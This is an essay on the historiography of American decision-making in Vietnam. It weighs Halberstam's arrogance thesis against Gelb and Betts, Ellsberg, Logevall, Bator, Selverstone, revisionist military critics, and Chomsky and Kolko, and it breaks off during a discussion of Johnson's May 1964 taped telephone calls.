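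Gelb and Betts (1979) argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* that American foreign policy failed in Vietnam while the decision-making system worked much as it always does. Presidents heard the bad news, looked at the options and chose something in the middle, with Congress and most voters behind them, and the war was lost. Gelb and Betts thought it dangerously comforting to assume, as most postmortems did, that somebody must have blundered, because this suggests that leaders who understood what they were doing would have stayed out.

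### The quarrel over the quagmire

The book's main target was a view that Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who had worked in Kennedy's White House, put forward in *The Bitter Heritage* (1967). A reviewer in The New York Review of Books called Schlesinger's book a clear statement of opposition to Johnson's policy. Schlesinger described Vietnam as "a triumph of the politics of inadvertence." In his account, Eisenhower's support for Saigon led, two presidents later, to a land war in Asia that no president wanted, and officials reasonably regarded each step as the last they would need. He called the story "a tragedy without villains" and thought it idle and unfair to look for guilty men.

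This is the quagmire thesis. It is less critical of the officials than Halberstam is, but it also holds only if they expected their measures to succeed.

Before he read the Pentagon Papers, Daniel Ellsberg assumed that bad advice had misled the presidents, according to POV's *In Context*. The documents persuaded him that every president since Truman had heard from some advisers that the war was unwinnable. In an essay published in spring 1971, shortly before the leak, he replaced Schlesinger's image of a stumbling president with "a leader striding with his eyes open into what he sees as quicksand," a line quoted in Kirkus Reviews (1972).

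Ellsberg (1972), in *Papers on the War*, reduced the presidents' behavior to three rules:

1. Do not lose South Vietnam to the communists, or appear likely to, before the next election.
2. Unless the first rule requires it, do not take any of ten drastic steps, which run from bombing through sending combat troops and mobilizing reserves to invading the North and using nuclear weapons.
3. In a crisis, make the risk of defeat over the next six months very low, and break only as many of those prohibitions as that takes.

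A president who follows these rules escalates only when Saigon is close to collapse, and only enough to survive the crisis. For a while the new effort seems to work, and as reports improve, officials begin to hope for a real victory and accept sacrifices they would earlier have refused. The communists then match the effort, and the next crisis puts more American prestige at stake. Ellsberg called this the stalemate machine. Unlike the quagmire thesis, it explains why officials could be gloomy when they ordered an escalation and hopeful in the months after it. Time similarly concluded from the leaked documents that officials took each step almost in desperation because the previous one had failed.

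Schlesinger answered Ellsberg in October 1971 and treated Gelb as an ally. Gelb objected in The New York Review of Books that he agreed with neither man. He thought Ellsberg had gone "well beyond the evidence" in describing foreknowledge of disaster, because there had been plenty of optimism too. He thought leaders continued the war because they believed they had to, whether the forecasts were of success or failure.

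Two weeks later, again in The New York Review of Books, Schlesinger accepted much of this, including the point that prestige and the fear of a larger war had mattered more than predictions. But he noticed that Gelb had also called most intelligence reports ambiguous enough to support anyone who wanted to escalate, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone could see the quicksand. Schlesinger also still believed that Kennedy had expected to overcome an insurgency of 15,000 men, and that Johnson could not imagine the United States failing to defeat "a collection of night-riders in black pajamas."

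Morton Halperin, who had supervised the Pentagon study, tried to settle the dispute among Schlesinger, Ellsberg and Gelb in a January 1972 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that all three agreed that the leaders did not expect any step they authorized to bring military victory in the South, but thought Hanoi would eventually relent if the United States showed it would stay. All three also agreed that the leaders feared what defeat would do to American security and to their own hold on power. In Halperin's account, they disagreed about which of these beliefs would have had to change for the policy to change. Schlesinger pointed to the expectation that Hanoi would relent, Ellsberg to the fear of losing power at home, and Gelb to the fears about both security and politics.

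Halperin's list is more compatible with Halberstam's account than Halperin may have intended. Officials who thought that a small, poor country would give in once it understood American determination were showing confidence, even if they did not expect much from the next shipment of troops.

### Three tests of the system

Gelb and Betts give three criteria for saying that the system worked. The government consistently pursued the agreed goal of containment. Policy accommodated differences through compromise and always stayed near the center of opinion inside and outside the government. Officials considered virtually all views and made virtually all important decisions "without illusions about the odds for success."

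The evidence that American policy was consistent is strong. Every president from Truman to Johnson held that the communists must not take over by force, whatever else he changed. The linguist and antiwar writer Noam Chomsky found the same continuity in the Pentagon Papers. In *Vietnam: How Government Became Wolves* (1972), he called it damning because Washington had held to the principle "regardless of popular sentiment" in Vietnam.

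Gelb and Betts concede that Americans did not want a long war. But they say that until 1968, more people wanted to end it by escalating than by letting the communists win. The opponents felt more strongly by 1967, so Johnson gave something to each side. In his foreword to the 2016 edition of their book, the journalist Fareed Zakaria recalls Henry Kissinger's remark that most national security memos offer a president nuclear war, total capitulation and the moderate policy the author favors. Zakaria thinks the United States chose the moderate policy in Vietnam for fifteen years.

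Only the claim about illusions conflicts with Halberstam. Gelb and Betts found genuine optimism mainly in a few short periods: late 1953, 1957 to 1959, 1962 and early 1963, and late 1967. Presidents made their main escalations at other times, when the situation looked worst. They also heard from the doubters, almost all of whom ended up supporting the critical decisions on aid, troops and bombing.

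The presidents in this account knew roughly what they were risking. They accepted a war they would probably not win to avoid a defeat they thought worse. Their choice is closer to what Niebuhr meant by tragedy than to what he meant by irony, the word in the book's title.

### The rule not to lose

Gelb and Betts argue that reasonable choices led to disaster because they all followed from one fixed rule, that the United States must not lose Vietnam to communism by force. Leaders cared about Vietnam mainly because of what its loss would mean elsewhere. In 1971 Gelb thought they had continued the war mainly to protect American prestige and prevent a larger war, and he complained that Ellsberg overstated the importance of elections. By 2016 he had largely come to agree with Ellsberg. He wrote in a new preface that, to the presidents, losing Vietnam meant losing the White House, "the ultimate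 domino."

The rule excluded withdrawal. Gelb and Betts think the United States might have defeated the communists with some combination of nuclear weapons, a million troops, attacks on every sanctuary, unrestricted bombing, a nearly perfect pacification program and fundamental reform in Saigon. No president approved these measures, for fear of war with China or the Soviet Union and of the reaction at home. The remaining choice was to do the least that would prevent defeat.

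In November 1961, Taylor, Rostow, McNamara and Rusk told Kennedy, in effect, to accept all of Taylor's proposals and make an unequivocal commitment, or else not to expect much improvement. He went about halfway. In 1964 and 1965, the Joint Chiefs promised success in the air war only if they could bomb all the targets from the start, over eight weeks, but Johnson released the targets over four years. In *Misadventure Revisited*, Betts (1983) adds an example from 1967, when Wheeler and General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, told Johnson that the war would remain an indecisive "meat-grinder" at current troop levels. They said it could last three years with 95,000 more men, or two with 195,000 more. Johnson authorized 55,000 more.

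Gelb and Betts infer that because only the largest proposals came with promises of victory, a president who chose less had no reason to expect to win. This does not quite follow, since presidents know that generals tend to ask for more than they need, and Kennedy could have cut Taylor's request in half believing that half would be enough. The inference is much more convincing for 1967, when the generals estimated how long the war would last at each troop level and Johnson chose a level below all those they said would end it.

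Gelb and Betts say that after the summer of 1965, Johnson moved from doing the minimum necessary to doing the maximum he thought diplomacy and politics would allow. The aim was still to hold on until Hanoi negotiated or its forces faded away, a strategy they call perseverance. It was a test of wills. The North Vietnamese had the advantage of fighting in their own country, and they could largely choose when to engage and therefore how many men to lose. Both governments understood that American public opinion was the weak point.

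Johnson offered to leave the communists in control of the North and to let those in the South seek power as communist parties did in France and Italy. He thought Hanoi would eventually have to agree. But the Vietnamese were fighting over who would govern the country, and neither side would risk its survival on an election. Gelb and Betts count Johnson's expectation among the American miscalculations, and it is a large exception to their claim that officials had no illusions. Perseverance could work only if Hanoi settled or gave up, so misjudging what Hanoi would accept also meant misjudging the odds.

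### The dilemmas, and the decision to bomb

Gelb and Betts describe six dilemmas that kept presidents on this course. As the United States' stake in South Vietnam grew, its leverage over the South Vietnamese shrank. Saigon's leaders ignored American threats to leave because they could see that Washington had as much to lose as they did. Pressing them hard on land reform or corruption might also bring down their government, but leaving them alone kept it too weak to survive.

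Sending American troops offended Vietnamese nationalists and risked turning the conflict into what Kennedy called "a white man's war," which he thought unwinnable. But without more American involvement, Saigon seemed certain to lose. Playing down each new step calmed voters at home but made the United States look irresolute to Hanoi. A president could expect political attacks whether he escalated or not, though until 1968 accusations of softness seemed harder to bear.

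The sixth dilemma was whether reform or American help should come first. Truman, Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson all made reform a condition of further aid, then gave the aid without it. Their Vietnamese allies had no reason to reform if the help came first, but if Washington waited, the government might soon collapse.

The decision to bomb North Vietnam shows how this worked. By late 1964, after repeated coups, American officials considered the Saigon government too precarious to deserve more help but unlikely to survive without it. In November Westmoreland wanted to delay the bombing until the government was on firmer ground. McNamara said that the political situation would not get stronger and that Washington had to go ahead anyway. Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon, was certain that stronger action would help there but not that it would be enough. Saigon's weakness became a reason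 to bomb, because McNamara concluded that doing so could at least buy time, possibly years.

In January William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the State Department's senior official for East Asia, prepared notes with two aides for a meeting with Rusk. They thought stronger action was unlikely to make Hanoi call off the war, but they saw "some faint hope" that it would improve matters in South Vietnam and expected it to leave the United States better placed to defend Thailand in any case. On February 7 McGeorge Bundy urged Johnson to begin sustained bombing, though he realized it might fail. He argued that even if it did, it would weaken the charge that the United States had not done all it could, a charge that would matter in many countries, "including our own."

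Rolling Thunder began in March, when the government in Saigon was hardly more stable than before. The bombing also made the next round of bargaining harder. Once American pilots were attacking the North and marines were guarding their airfields, nobody in Saigon had much reason to believe that the United States would leave over an unkept promise of land reform. Each argument for bombing makes sense by itself, but none of these men said at what point losing South Vietnam would become the better choice.

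### A process without a limit on cost

Herbert Schandler, a retired Army officer and historian of Johnson's 1968 decisions, raised this objection before the book appeared. He said officials never measured the ultimate military toll of going in because they assumed that staying out would be worse. In his account, they only had to consider whether the public would keep supporting the war.

Gelb and Betts call him half right. They reply that officials did measure the possible ultimate costs, and also expected to lose public support if they did not intervene. Betts later gave the example of McNamara, who estimated privately in late 1965 that the war might need 600,000 American troops by 1967, more than the United States ever sent, and admitted that even this number "will not guarantee success."

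The reply answers what Schandler literally wrote but misses his point, because an estimate doesn't set a limit. Gelb and Betts themselves concede that the system never forced officials to decide early how much total cost they would tolerate, and they suggest this may be its most significant failing. They blame democracy more than the officials. Elected leaders answer for near-term results, so they find it hard to accept a disastrous loss now to avoid a larger one later. Gelb and Betts also warn, fairly, that without such pressures Johnson might have escalated further.

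Ellsberg (1999), in *The Desperate Proposal Pattern*, describes the reasoning that can follow when nobody sets a limit. While working on the 1961 decisions for the Pentagon Papers, he kept finding recommendations that the president take a course because it was the only one with a chance of winning, or the only one that ruled out defeat in the short run. The proposals did not estimate the chance of winning or the consequences of failure.

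Ellsberg points out that this is rational only if victory counts as 1, defeat counts as 0 and nothing else counts. The value of each option is then its probability of victory. A war with a 5 percent chance of success scores 0.05 and withdrawal scores 0, so war is the better choice however many people it kills. If the war's losses count for even a tenth of the value of victory, war scores 0.05 minus 0.10, or −0.05, and withdrawal is better.

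Someone who expected the fall of Saigon to lead to a world war could reply that defeat should count as far worse than 0. Even a small chance of avoiding it would then justify escalation. So the case for escalation depended on how bad defeat would be, which was the question officials examined least. In 1971 Gelb wrote that the anticommunism and power politics behind the war were "articles of faith" that nobody had seriously debated.

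That admission does not fit well with the claim that the system considered virtually all views. Officials considered many views about how to hold South Vietnam but gave little serious attention to whether losing it would be a calamity. The Brookings Institution, which published the book, writes that the resolve Gelb and Betts describe "did not allow for alternative perspectives."

Officials could have tested the premise. Gelb recalls in his preface that Johnson sent Clark Clifford, before he became secretary of defense, to visit the Asian countries that were supposed to fall next. Clifford found their governments so unworried that he began to turn against the war. Those countries had rarely contributed the troops or money that Washington expected. American intelligence analysts had also known since the late 1950s about growing tension between China and the Soviet Union, which made a single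 advancing communist bloc less plausible.

Gelb and Betts answer that if every failed policy proved that the system had failed, there would be no difference between substance and process, and that no system can make up for an error that nearly everyone in authority shares. The first point is sound, since good procedures sometimes lead to bad results. The second concedes too much, because one reason to hear many views is to catch mistakes that most people are making. Their criteria are also easy to meet, since a government could pursue any popular mistake consistently and by compromise. By 2016 Gelb was writing that failure was built into "who we are, how we think and act," which sounds more like a criticism of the system than a defense of it.

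Reviewers still admired the book. *Foreign Affairs* said that a historian allowed only one book on the American involvement should choose this one, and Mueller (1982), in *Vietnam Revised*, placed it among the first works to challenge a literature he found shrill and accusing. Schlesinger had already objected to the phrase "the system worked" in 1971, because Taylor, a major participant, had called American intelligence very poor. The objection was weak because Schlesinger admitted he did not know which intelligence Taylor meant. He also remarked that Gelb had still been working in the Pentagon while he himself was attacking the escalation. Halperin replied that Gelb had spent those years working for withdrawal. Even so, Gelb was judging a system he had served in, and he relied partly on a study he had directed.

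### Other advisers with the same premise

In his 1972 letter, Halperin wrote that if Gelb is right, the leaders would have carried on even if they had foreseen all the difficulties, as long as they believed that holding South Vietnam was vital to American security and to their own political interests. More capable advisers who shared that belief would then have given better estimates to presidents who were already acting on poor odds. Advisers who knew Vietnam well would have explained more fully why Saigon was weak, but Washington usually took that weakness as a reason to do more.

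Eisenhower's administration offers some support for this view. In November 1954 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, sent General Lawton Collins to Saigon and told him that the chances of saving the situation were no better than one in ten. Dulles still went ahead, and cabled Collins that the investment was justified even if it only bought time to build up strength elsewhere in the region. So a cabinet with no reputation for brilliance made the commitment to Diem while thinking it would probably fail. But the investment at that stage was mostly money and advisers, so it doesn't show that the same men would have sent half a million troops.

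Laos is harder for Gelb and Betts to explain. The day before Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower told him that Laos was the key to Southeast Asia, and that if it fell the United States would have to write off the whole area. Kennedy nevertheless accepted a neutral coalition government there in 1962. Gelb and Betts say he did so partly to make his stand in Vietnam. That may be true, but he still compromised over a country his predecessor considered decisive, just as Eisenhower had accepted the loss of North Vietnam in 1954. Presidents evidently had some freedom to decide which losses they could accept.

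Humbler advisers might have made a difference if they had doubted their ability to predict what Thailand or Indonesia would do after Saigon fell. That doubt would have given them a reason to question the rule against losing South Vietnam, and they could have started, as Clifford did, by consulting governments in the region. Doubting only that the bombing would work would have left them in the same position as McNamara and the Bundys, who recommended it anyway.

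## Views that place the cause elsewhere: the president, the strategy or the aims

Halberstam and his critics Gelb and Betts disagree mainly about how officials judged their chances of success. Other writers look for the cause elsewhere. Some say Johnson could have refused the war but chose it. Others say the war was worth fighting but Washington fought it badly. A few on the left say officials were protecting American power and business, and that their good intentions explain very little.

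### Whether Johnson could have left

The historian Fredrik Logevall's *Choosing War* (1999) concentrates on what he calls the long 1964, from late August 1963 to late February 1965. In an interview for the Wilson Center's *Vietnam Tragedy Could Have Been Averted, Claims Author of New Study*, he said that foreign governments began seeking a settlement at the start of this period. By the end of the period, Johnson had decided to take over the fighting, and an early settlement had become much harder to imagine.

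*Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (Logevall, 2004) finds weaknesses in every reason historians had given for their common view that any president would have had to escalate. The most respected Democrats in the Senate, including Richard Russell, Mike Mansfield and William Fulbright, opposed a large war, as did leading newspapers. Early in 1965 large majorities of the public favored negotiations and keeping the commitment at its existing level. Almost every ally except Australia resisted American pressure to join the war. The government in Saigon was so inept that Johnson could plausibly have said the United States had done its part. Hanoi had also told the UN secretary general in the autumn of 1964 that it would talk.

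Logevall's best evidence comes from Hubert Humphrey, who had fought communists in the labor unions after the Second World War and knew Democratic politics at least as well as Johnson did. In February 1965, a month after becoming vice president, Humphrey wrote to Johnson that 1965 was "the year of minimum political risk" for cutting losses in Vietnam. Johnson had just beaten Goldwater in a landslide and for once had little to fear from the Republican right, but Humphrey expected a bigger war to turn liberals, independents and labor against him. Johnson was annoyed and kept Humphrey out of meetings on Vietnam for most of a year.

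The generals' estimates supported Humphrey. In July 1965 the commandant of the Marine Corps, Wallace Greene, told Johnson that victory would take five years and 500,000 troops. On that timetable, Johnson would face the 1968 election in the middle of a large war, as the Democrats had in 1952. Johnson blamed their defeat that year on the loss of China, but Logevall thinks the stalemate in Korea was the more likely cause.

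Logevall admits that all this makes the decision hard to explain. He argues that Johnson escalated because it was the easiest course in the short run and because he dreaded the personal humiliation of defeat, which for him included a negotiated withdrawal. Logevall also blames the British government and the Senate Democrats, who foresaw trouble but said little about it in public.

*That Lousy War*, a review in First Things, accepts nearly all of Logevall's facts but rejects his conclusions. It argues that Johnson's decisions should be judged by how things looked to him, and that it is not much use to know that a wiser man would have chosen differently. It also argues that any neutral coalition in Saigon would have collapsed, with a sharp backlash in the United States. These objections are stronger against the prospect of a lasting settlement than against withdrawal. Logevall's argument requires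 only that Johnson could have survived politically with a flimsy agreement as cover. Humphrey's memo shows that an experienced politician thought he could, but does not prove it, since Humphrey would not have had to face the Senate afterward.

Logevall finds that officials' overconfidence about the fighting is "seldom seen in the vast internal record." He does find arrogance in their assumption that they had a right to be in Vietnam and to tell the Vietnamese what kind of society to build. The strategic hamlets are a good example. But people of ordinary ability can make the same assumption, and Logevall places the main responsibility on the president, who had not been recruited for his brilliance.

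### The war and the Great Society

Francis Bator thought Johnson had much less freedom to choose than Logevall allows. Bator, an economist, handled European affairs as Johnson's deputy national security adviser and admits that he remained fond of Johnson. In *No Good Choices*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he asks why Johnson approved a large ground war in July 1965 and why he then hid it.

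On June 7 General Westmoreland asked for a large, open-ended increase in combat troops and for permission to pursue the enemy throughout South Vietnam. Carrying out his plan openly would have meant calling up the reserves, raising taxes, asking Congress for a new resolution and explaining the war on evening television. McGeorge Bundy called the plan "rash to the point of folly" and preferred to stop at about 100,000 men and assess how they performed. Johnson approved nearly all the troops but dropped every measure that would have shown the public what he was doing. He announced the deployment at a midday press conference, where he also named a new Supreme Court justice, and said that sending the troops implied no change in policy.

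Bator thinks Johnson was counting votes in Congress, where the Medicare bill, which gave health insurance to the elderly, and the voting rights bill were in their last stages. Under the Senate's rules, 34 senators could block a bill by refusing to end debate, and Bator counts 20 from the Deep South and 14 conservative Republicans who might have done so. An open debate on the war would have let them argue that the country couldn't pay for both the war and Johnson's domestic programs. Leaving Vietnam would have given them an even stronger line of attack, a new version of "Who lost China?"

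Some good documents support the view that Johnson was protecting his domestic legislation. On July 17 McNamara's deputy, Cyrus Vance, cabled that Johnson believed a larger budget request "will kill domestic legislative program." Two days later Bundy listed reasons for not asking Congress for the war's full first-year cost, including that the request would help the enemies of the president's domestic program. Johnson crossed that reason out and told him to rewrite the paper without it. In handwritten notes of July 27, Bundy called protecting the legislation the president's "unspoken object."

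All three documents concern how much money to request or how to present the decision. They are strong evidence that Johnson went to war quietly to protect the Great Society, but much weaker evidence that he went to war to protect it. Bator doubts that Johnson would have left Vietnam even if he had had no bills to protect. Logevall is skeptical that the Great Society explains even the quietness. He suspects that Johnson avoided a debate because it would have exposed how many senators opposed the war. Bator replies that the index of Logevall's book has two references to the Great Society and none to Medicare or voting rights. This is a fair criticism, since Logevall is so sure that Johnson's domestic program was safe. Johnson may well have feared both losing his bills and exposing the opposition in the Senate.

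If Bator is right, liberal idealism contributed to the disaster because Johnson misled the country about the war partly to secure Medicare and voting rights for Black Southerners. He was not acting out of overconfidence, since he told McNamara on July 2 that "we know it's going to be bad." In Niebuhr's terms, this too is closer to tragedy than to irony.

Bator also calls it silly to think that Johnson felt outclassed by his Harvard advisers. Bundy wanted fewer troops and more candor in July 1965, and Johnson overruled him on both. But in February Bundy had urged bombing the North, and Johnson had accepted that advice.

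### What Kennedy ordered in October 1963

If Kennedy would have withdrawn from Vietnam while keeping the same advisers, their brilliance can't have been the deciding cause of the escalation. Halberstam does not discuss the main evidence for this possibility, an order Kennedy approved six weeks before his death.

When McNamara and General Taylor returned from Saigon at the beginning of October 1963, they recommended a schedule under which most of the Americans in Vietnam could leave by the end of 1965, with the first 1,000 of about 17,000 leaving by the end of 1963. The White House announced the timetable on October 2. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 263* (1963), issued on October 11, recorded that Kennedy approved these recommendations but wanted no formal announcement that the withdrawal of the 1,000 was going ahead.

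The economist James Galbraith, building on work by the former Army intelligence officer John Newman, argues in Boston Review (2003) that Kennedy's approval of the withdrawal was a decision to leave whether or not the war was going well. The minutes of October 5 show Kennedy saying that officials should not raise the withdrawal formally with Diem, which counts against some historians' view that it was meant to put pressure on him. McNamara also recalled that Kennedy approved the withdrawal even though his advisers disagreed badly about progress in the war. Noam Chomsky, a critic of Kennedy, replied that nothing in the internal record before the assassination "even hints at withdrawal without victory."

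Kennedy secretly taped many of these meetings. In *The Kennedy Vietnam Tapes*, Selverstone shows that McNamara was the one pressing for withdrawal. "We need a way to get out of Vietnam," he told Kennedy on October 2. Kennedy accepted 1965 as a target but added that if it didn't work out, "we'll get a new date." That evening he worried that an announcement would look too optimistic if the war went badly. McNamara assured him that they had chosen the thousand men so that nobody could say their absence made a difference. He thought the plan would help with Fulbright and others who feared being bogged down in Asia for decades.

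Marc Selverstone's book *The Kennedy Withdrawal* (2022) makes the plan look even more improvised. An excerpt on the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral History* page describes how William Sullivan, a State Department aide on the mission, called the 1965 date "totally unrealistic" and believed he had had it removed from the report. Taylor wanted the date included because he thought the South Vietnamese would depend on the Americans forever unless they expected them to leave. He and McNamara probably restored it about 80 minutes before they saw the president. The first 1,000 men were to leave whatever happened, while the rest of the withdrawal depended on military conditions.

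Selverstone's reading fits the tapes better than Galbraith's. Kennedy did order a small withdrawal, but nobody can tell from it what he would have done in 1965, with Saigon close to collapse. Johnson was less receptive to withdrawal from the start. In a February 1964 call, he told McNamara that he had always thought it foolish to talk about withdrawing. Kennedys and King's *David Halberstam and The Second Biggest Lie Ever Told*, a fierce defense of Kennedy, quotes the recording.

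McNamara's behavior tests Halberstam's thesis better than guesses about Kennedy do. In October 1963 he urged a hesitant Kennedy to plan a way out, and in July 1965 he brought Johnson a plan for a much larger war. His mind and methods were the same both times, but he was serving a different president and South Vietnam was in far worse condition, so his ability alone can't explain the escalation. Confidence may still have played a part, because the plan to leave also relied on it. Taylor expected to win by the end of 1964 outside the Mekong Delta and by the end of 1965 within it, and McNamara was sure he could train the Vietnamese to take over on schedule.

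### A war worth fighting, badly fought

Writers who defend the war's purpose call themselves revisionists, because most academic historians think the United States should have stayed out. One of them, the military historian Mark Moyar, complains in *Vietnam: Historians at War* that scholars judge decisions in Washington without knowing enough about events in Vietnam. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXI-42* recounts a later and nearly opposite complaint by Logevall and Daniel Bessner, that recent histories give local and foreign actors too much weight and American policymakers too little.

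H. R. McMaster, an Army officer who later became President Trump's national security adviser, blamed both the civilians and the generals in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). The Joint Chiefs thought that gradually increasing pressure on Hanoi would fail and that the war would need far more men. But each wanted a large role for his own service, so they rarely agreed on an alternative. Johnson and McNamara exploited this division. When members of Congress asked questions, the chiefs did not tell them what they thought. McMaster's list of the leaders' failings begins with "arrogance, weakness, lying in the pursuit of self-interest."

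Johnson had heard at least one blunt forecast, Greene's estimate of 500,000 troops, so the chiefs' silence mattered most for Congress and the public, who had not heard one. The effect of more candor is also unclear. The chiefs wanted a bigger war, and an honest debate might have led to one or frightened the country into withdrawing.

Colonel Harry Summers thought the Army had fought the wrong enemy. *On Strategy* (1982) opens with a conversation in Hanoi in April 1975, in which Summers told a North Vietnamese colonel that the North had never beaten the Americans on the battlefield. The colonel replied that this might be so, but it was also irrelevant. Drawing on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, Summers argued that the guerrillas had been a screen for North Vietnam's regular army, whose tanks took Saigon that same month. He would have put American divisions across the infiltration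 routes, including those in Laos, and left the guerrillas to the South Vietnamese. He thought McNamara's analysts had good methods for preparing an army but none for using it in war.

Another officer, Andrew Krepinevich, reached the opposite conclusion in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986). He argued that the Army had fought too conventional a war in the hinterland and should have protected the populated areas. Bator reports that the Army's chief of staff and his deputy, Creighton Abrams, had similar doubts about Westmoreland's strategy in 1965. Johnson never made Westmoreland defend it. Bator thinks this was because Johnson was hiding the war and so couldn't easily argue with his general about how to fight it. The proposed remedies differ so much that it is hard to believe the civilians simply ignored an obvious way to win.

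Michael Lind's *Vietnam: The Necessary War* (1999) defends the decision to fight on Cold War grounds. He argues that neither superpower could move in Europe without risking a general war, so they tested each other's resolve by fighting in Korea and Indochina. In his view, a power that refused to fight there would have lost its allies. Lind thought Johnson should have limited losses by using small units to secure one village after another. He thought Americans would tolerate about 50,000 deaths in such a war, and that by 1968 the United States should have given up South Vietnam to keep public support for the wider Cold War. His main evidence is the run of pro-Soviet revolutions in the 1970s, from Angola and Ethiopia to Nicaragua, which he thinks the American defeat encouraged.

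A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied that the French had tried the same village-by-village method and lost. The Soviet gains did not last, and the war in Afghanistan helped destroy the Soviet Union. The review also quotes the historian David Kaiser, who found that South Vietnam's fall had "few repercussions outside of Indochina." Lind could argue that some of the revolutions might not have succeeded without South Vietnam's fall, but he would need to separate its influence from each country's own politics.

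Moyar goes furthest, using American and North Vietnamese documents in *Triumph Forsaken* (2006) to argue that South Vietnam was winning until its generals killed Diem in November 1963. He also holds Halberstam partly responsible. Halberstam and other reporters, relying in part on two sources who were secretly communist agents, wrote that Diem had to go, and Moyar thinks their articles helped persuade the generals and Ambassador Lodge of this.

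The coup did great damage. But Selverstone notes that by October 30, before the coup, the CIA was no longer confident of victory in the foreseeable future. The strategic hamlets in Long An had also begun to fall that summer, while Diem was still in power.

*In the Mind of McNamara*, Moyar's Washington Free Beacon review of a new McNamara biography, agrees that McNamara was too arrogant to take sound advice. Moyar thinks the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 gave McNamara too much faith in the academic theorists Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn. As he describes their theory, small doses of force would convince an enemy of American resolve and deter him from escalating. The North Vietnamese instead sent more men. He believes the heavier attacks the generals wanted could have brought victory, because China and the Soviet Union had no interest in entering the war. His claim about China is doubtful.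 China sent some 320,000 antiaircraft and engineering troops to North Vietnam between 1965 and 1969, and Johnson remembered that Chinese armies had entered the Korean War when American forces approached their border.

Moyar and McMaster find much the same arrogance in McNamara as Halberstam did, but they see it in how he overruled or manipulated the generals. Their argument explains why the United States lost but does little to explain why it fought. It also does not account for Westmoreland's strategy of attrition, which came from the Army rather than from Harvard or RAND.

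### Interests and their defenders

Chomsky objected to the idea of well-meaning experts. His 1967 essay "The Responsibility of Intellectuals" attacked the professors who served the government or defended it, mostly by quoting them. Arthur Schlesinger had admitted giving the press a false story about the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and Chomsky was struck by how little this bothered other intellectuals. He could find no tested body of theory that made Vietnam a question for experts. Two years later, in *American Power and the New Mandarins*, he quoted the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who thought order in countries like Vietnam depended on returning newly active groups to "a measure of passivity and defeatism."

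Chomsky argues that educated people used technocratic liberalism to justify American domination to themselves. He also disputes that the policy failed. In his view, the United States did not keep South Vietnam, but it wrecked the country so thoroughly that no other nation would want to follow Vietnam's example. If he is right, there is less of a failure to attribute to the policymakers' brilliance.

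In *The Roots of American Foreign Policy* (1969) and *Anatomy of a War* (1985), the historian Gabriel Kolko attributed the policy to Washington's desire for a world open to American trade and investment, with secure supplies of raw materials. In his view, Vietnam had little value in itself, but a successful revolution there might encourage others in places that mattered far more to American interests. Kolko traced the careers of more than two hundred senior officials from 1944 to 1960 and found that men from business, banking and corporate law held most of the important posts. Some government documents support him. A 1952 National Security Council paper called Southeast Asia the main source of the world's natural rubber and tin, and Eisenhower mentioned tin and tungsten at the press conference where he described the domino theory.

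Most of this evidence is from the early 1950s. By 1965 the officials were writing about reputation, elections and the state of Saigon, and McNaughton did not include trade in his percentage breakdown of American aims. Kolko could answer that American credibility protected the whole economic order, so officials didn't need to mention particular commodities such as rubber. That may be true, but it makes his theory very hard to test, because officials' silence about economic interests would then support it as much as their discussion of them.

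Chomsky shows convincingly that experts made excuses for the war, but his suggestion that good intentions had no part in it is weaker, since Johnson's private remarks about the Mekong offer sound sincere. Johnson could have sincerely wanted to bring electricity to Vietnamese farmers and still assumed that the United States should decide who governed them. Much of the testimony about the officials' good intentions comes from the officials themselves or from friends such as Schlesinger and Bator, who had reasons to be generous.

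If Chomsky and Kolko are right, more modest advisers would have served the same interests and probably fought the same war. Their explanation works best for the long American commitment that began under Truman. It explains the timing of the escalation less well, because the United States had much the same economic interests in 1962, when Kennedy compromised over Laos, as in 1965, when Johnson sent an army to Vietnam.

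## Did the officials expect to win?

Halberstam's account depends on officials having thought they could win the war, while Gelb and Betts's depends on their having doubted it. Historians can now compare the memoranda Johnson read with the telephone calls he secretly recorded. The Johnson Library did not release two of the most revealing calls, from May 1964, until February 1997, when the Los Angeles Times reported on them in *LBJ Viewed Vietnam in '64 as 'Damn Mess,' Tapes Show*.

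In *The architects of the Vietnam War knew it was doomed* (2026), an essay for *The Economist*, Fredrik Logevall concludes from this record that Halberstam and McNamara were wrong to blame hubris and ignorance, and finds "bleak realism" instead. He grants that the officials were not experts on Vietnam, but says they privately admitted that victory was far from assured. The documents support this claim better than the stronger one in the essay's title, that the officials knew the war was doomed.

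### Confidence before 1964

Some of these officials expected to win for a time. The plan of October 1963 to bring most Americans home by the end of 1965 assumed that the South Vietnamese would be winning by then. State Department officials argued that month that statistics on the war pointed to growing trouble. According to Coleman and Selverstone's *Lyndon B. Johnson and the Vietnam War*, the Pentagon's civilians and officers rejected this argument, but by December a review of the figures had proved the State Department right.

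Johnson also began by trying to win. He told his advisers to forget the social and political reforms Kennedy had stressed and to put military victory first. Logevall passes over this period quickly. He writes that Kennedy had doubted since a visit in 1951 that force could subdue Ho Chi Minh's cause. But Kennedy's Pentagon was confident in 1963.

So Halberstam's description fits 1963 fairly well. But much of this confidence had gone a year before Johnson sent the bombers and the troops, which weakens his argument. The Pentagon's historians found that the administration began planning for open war in the spring of 1964, a year before it publicly revealed what The New York Times called "its fear of defeat."

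### Johnson on the telephone

On the morning of May 27, 1964, Johnson asked Senator Russell for advice. In Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964*, Russell calls Vietnam a mess that is "going to get worse." Johnson spoke to McGeorge Bundy about half an hour later. Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964* records him saying that he had lain awake worrying about another Korea, with the Chinese coming in. He did not think Vietnam was "worth fighting for" or that "we can get out." That morning he had looked at the sergeant who brought him his papers, a father of six, and wondered what he would be ordering the man to Vietnam for.

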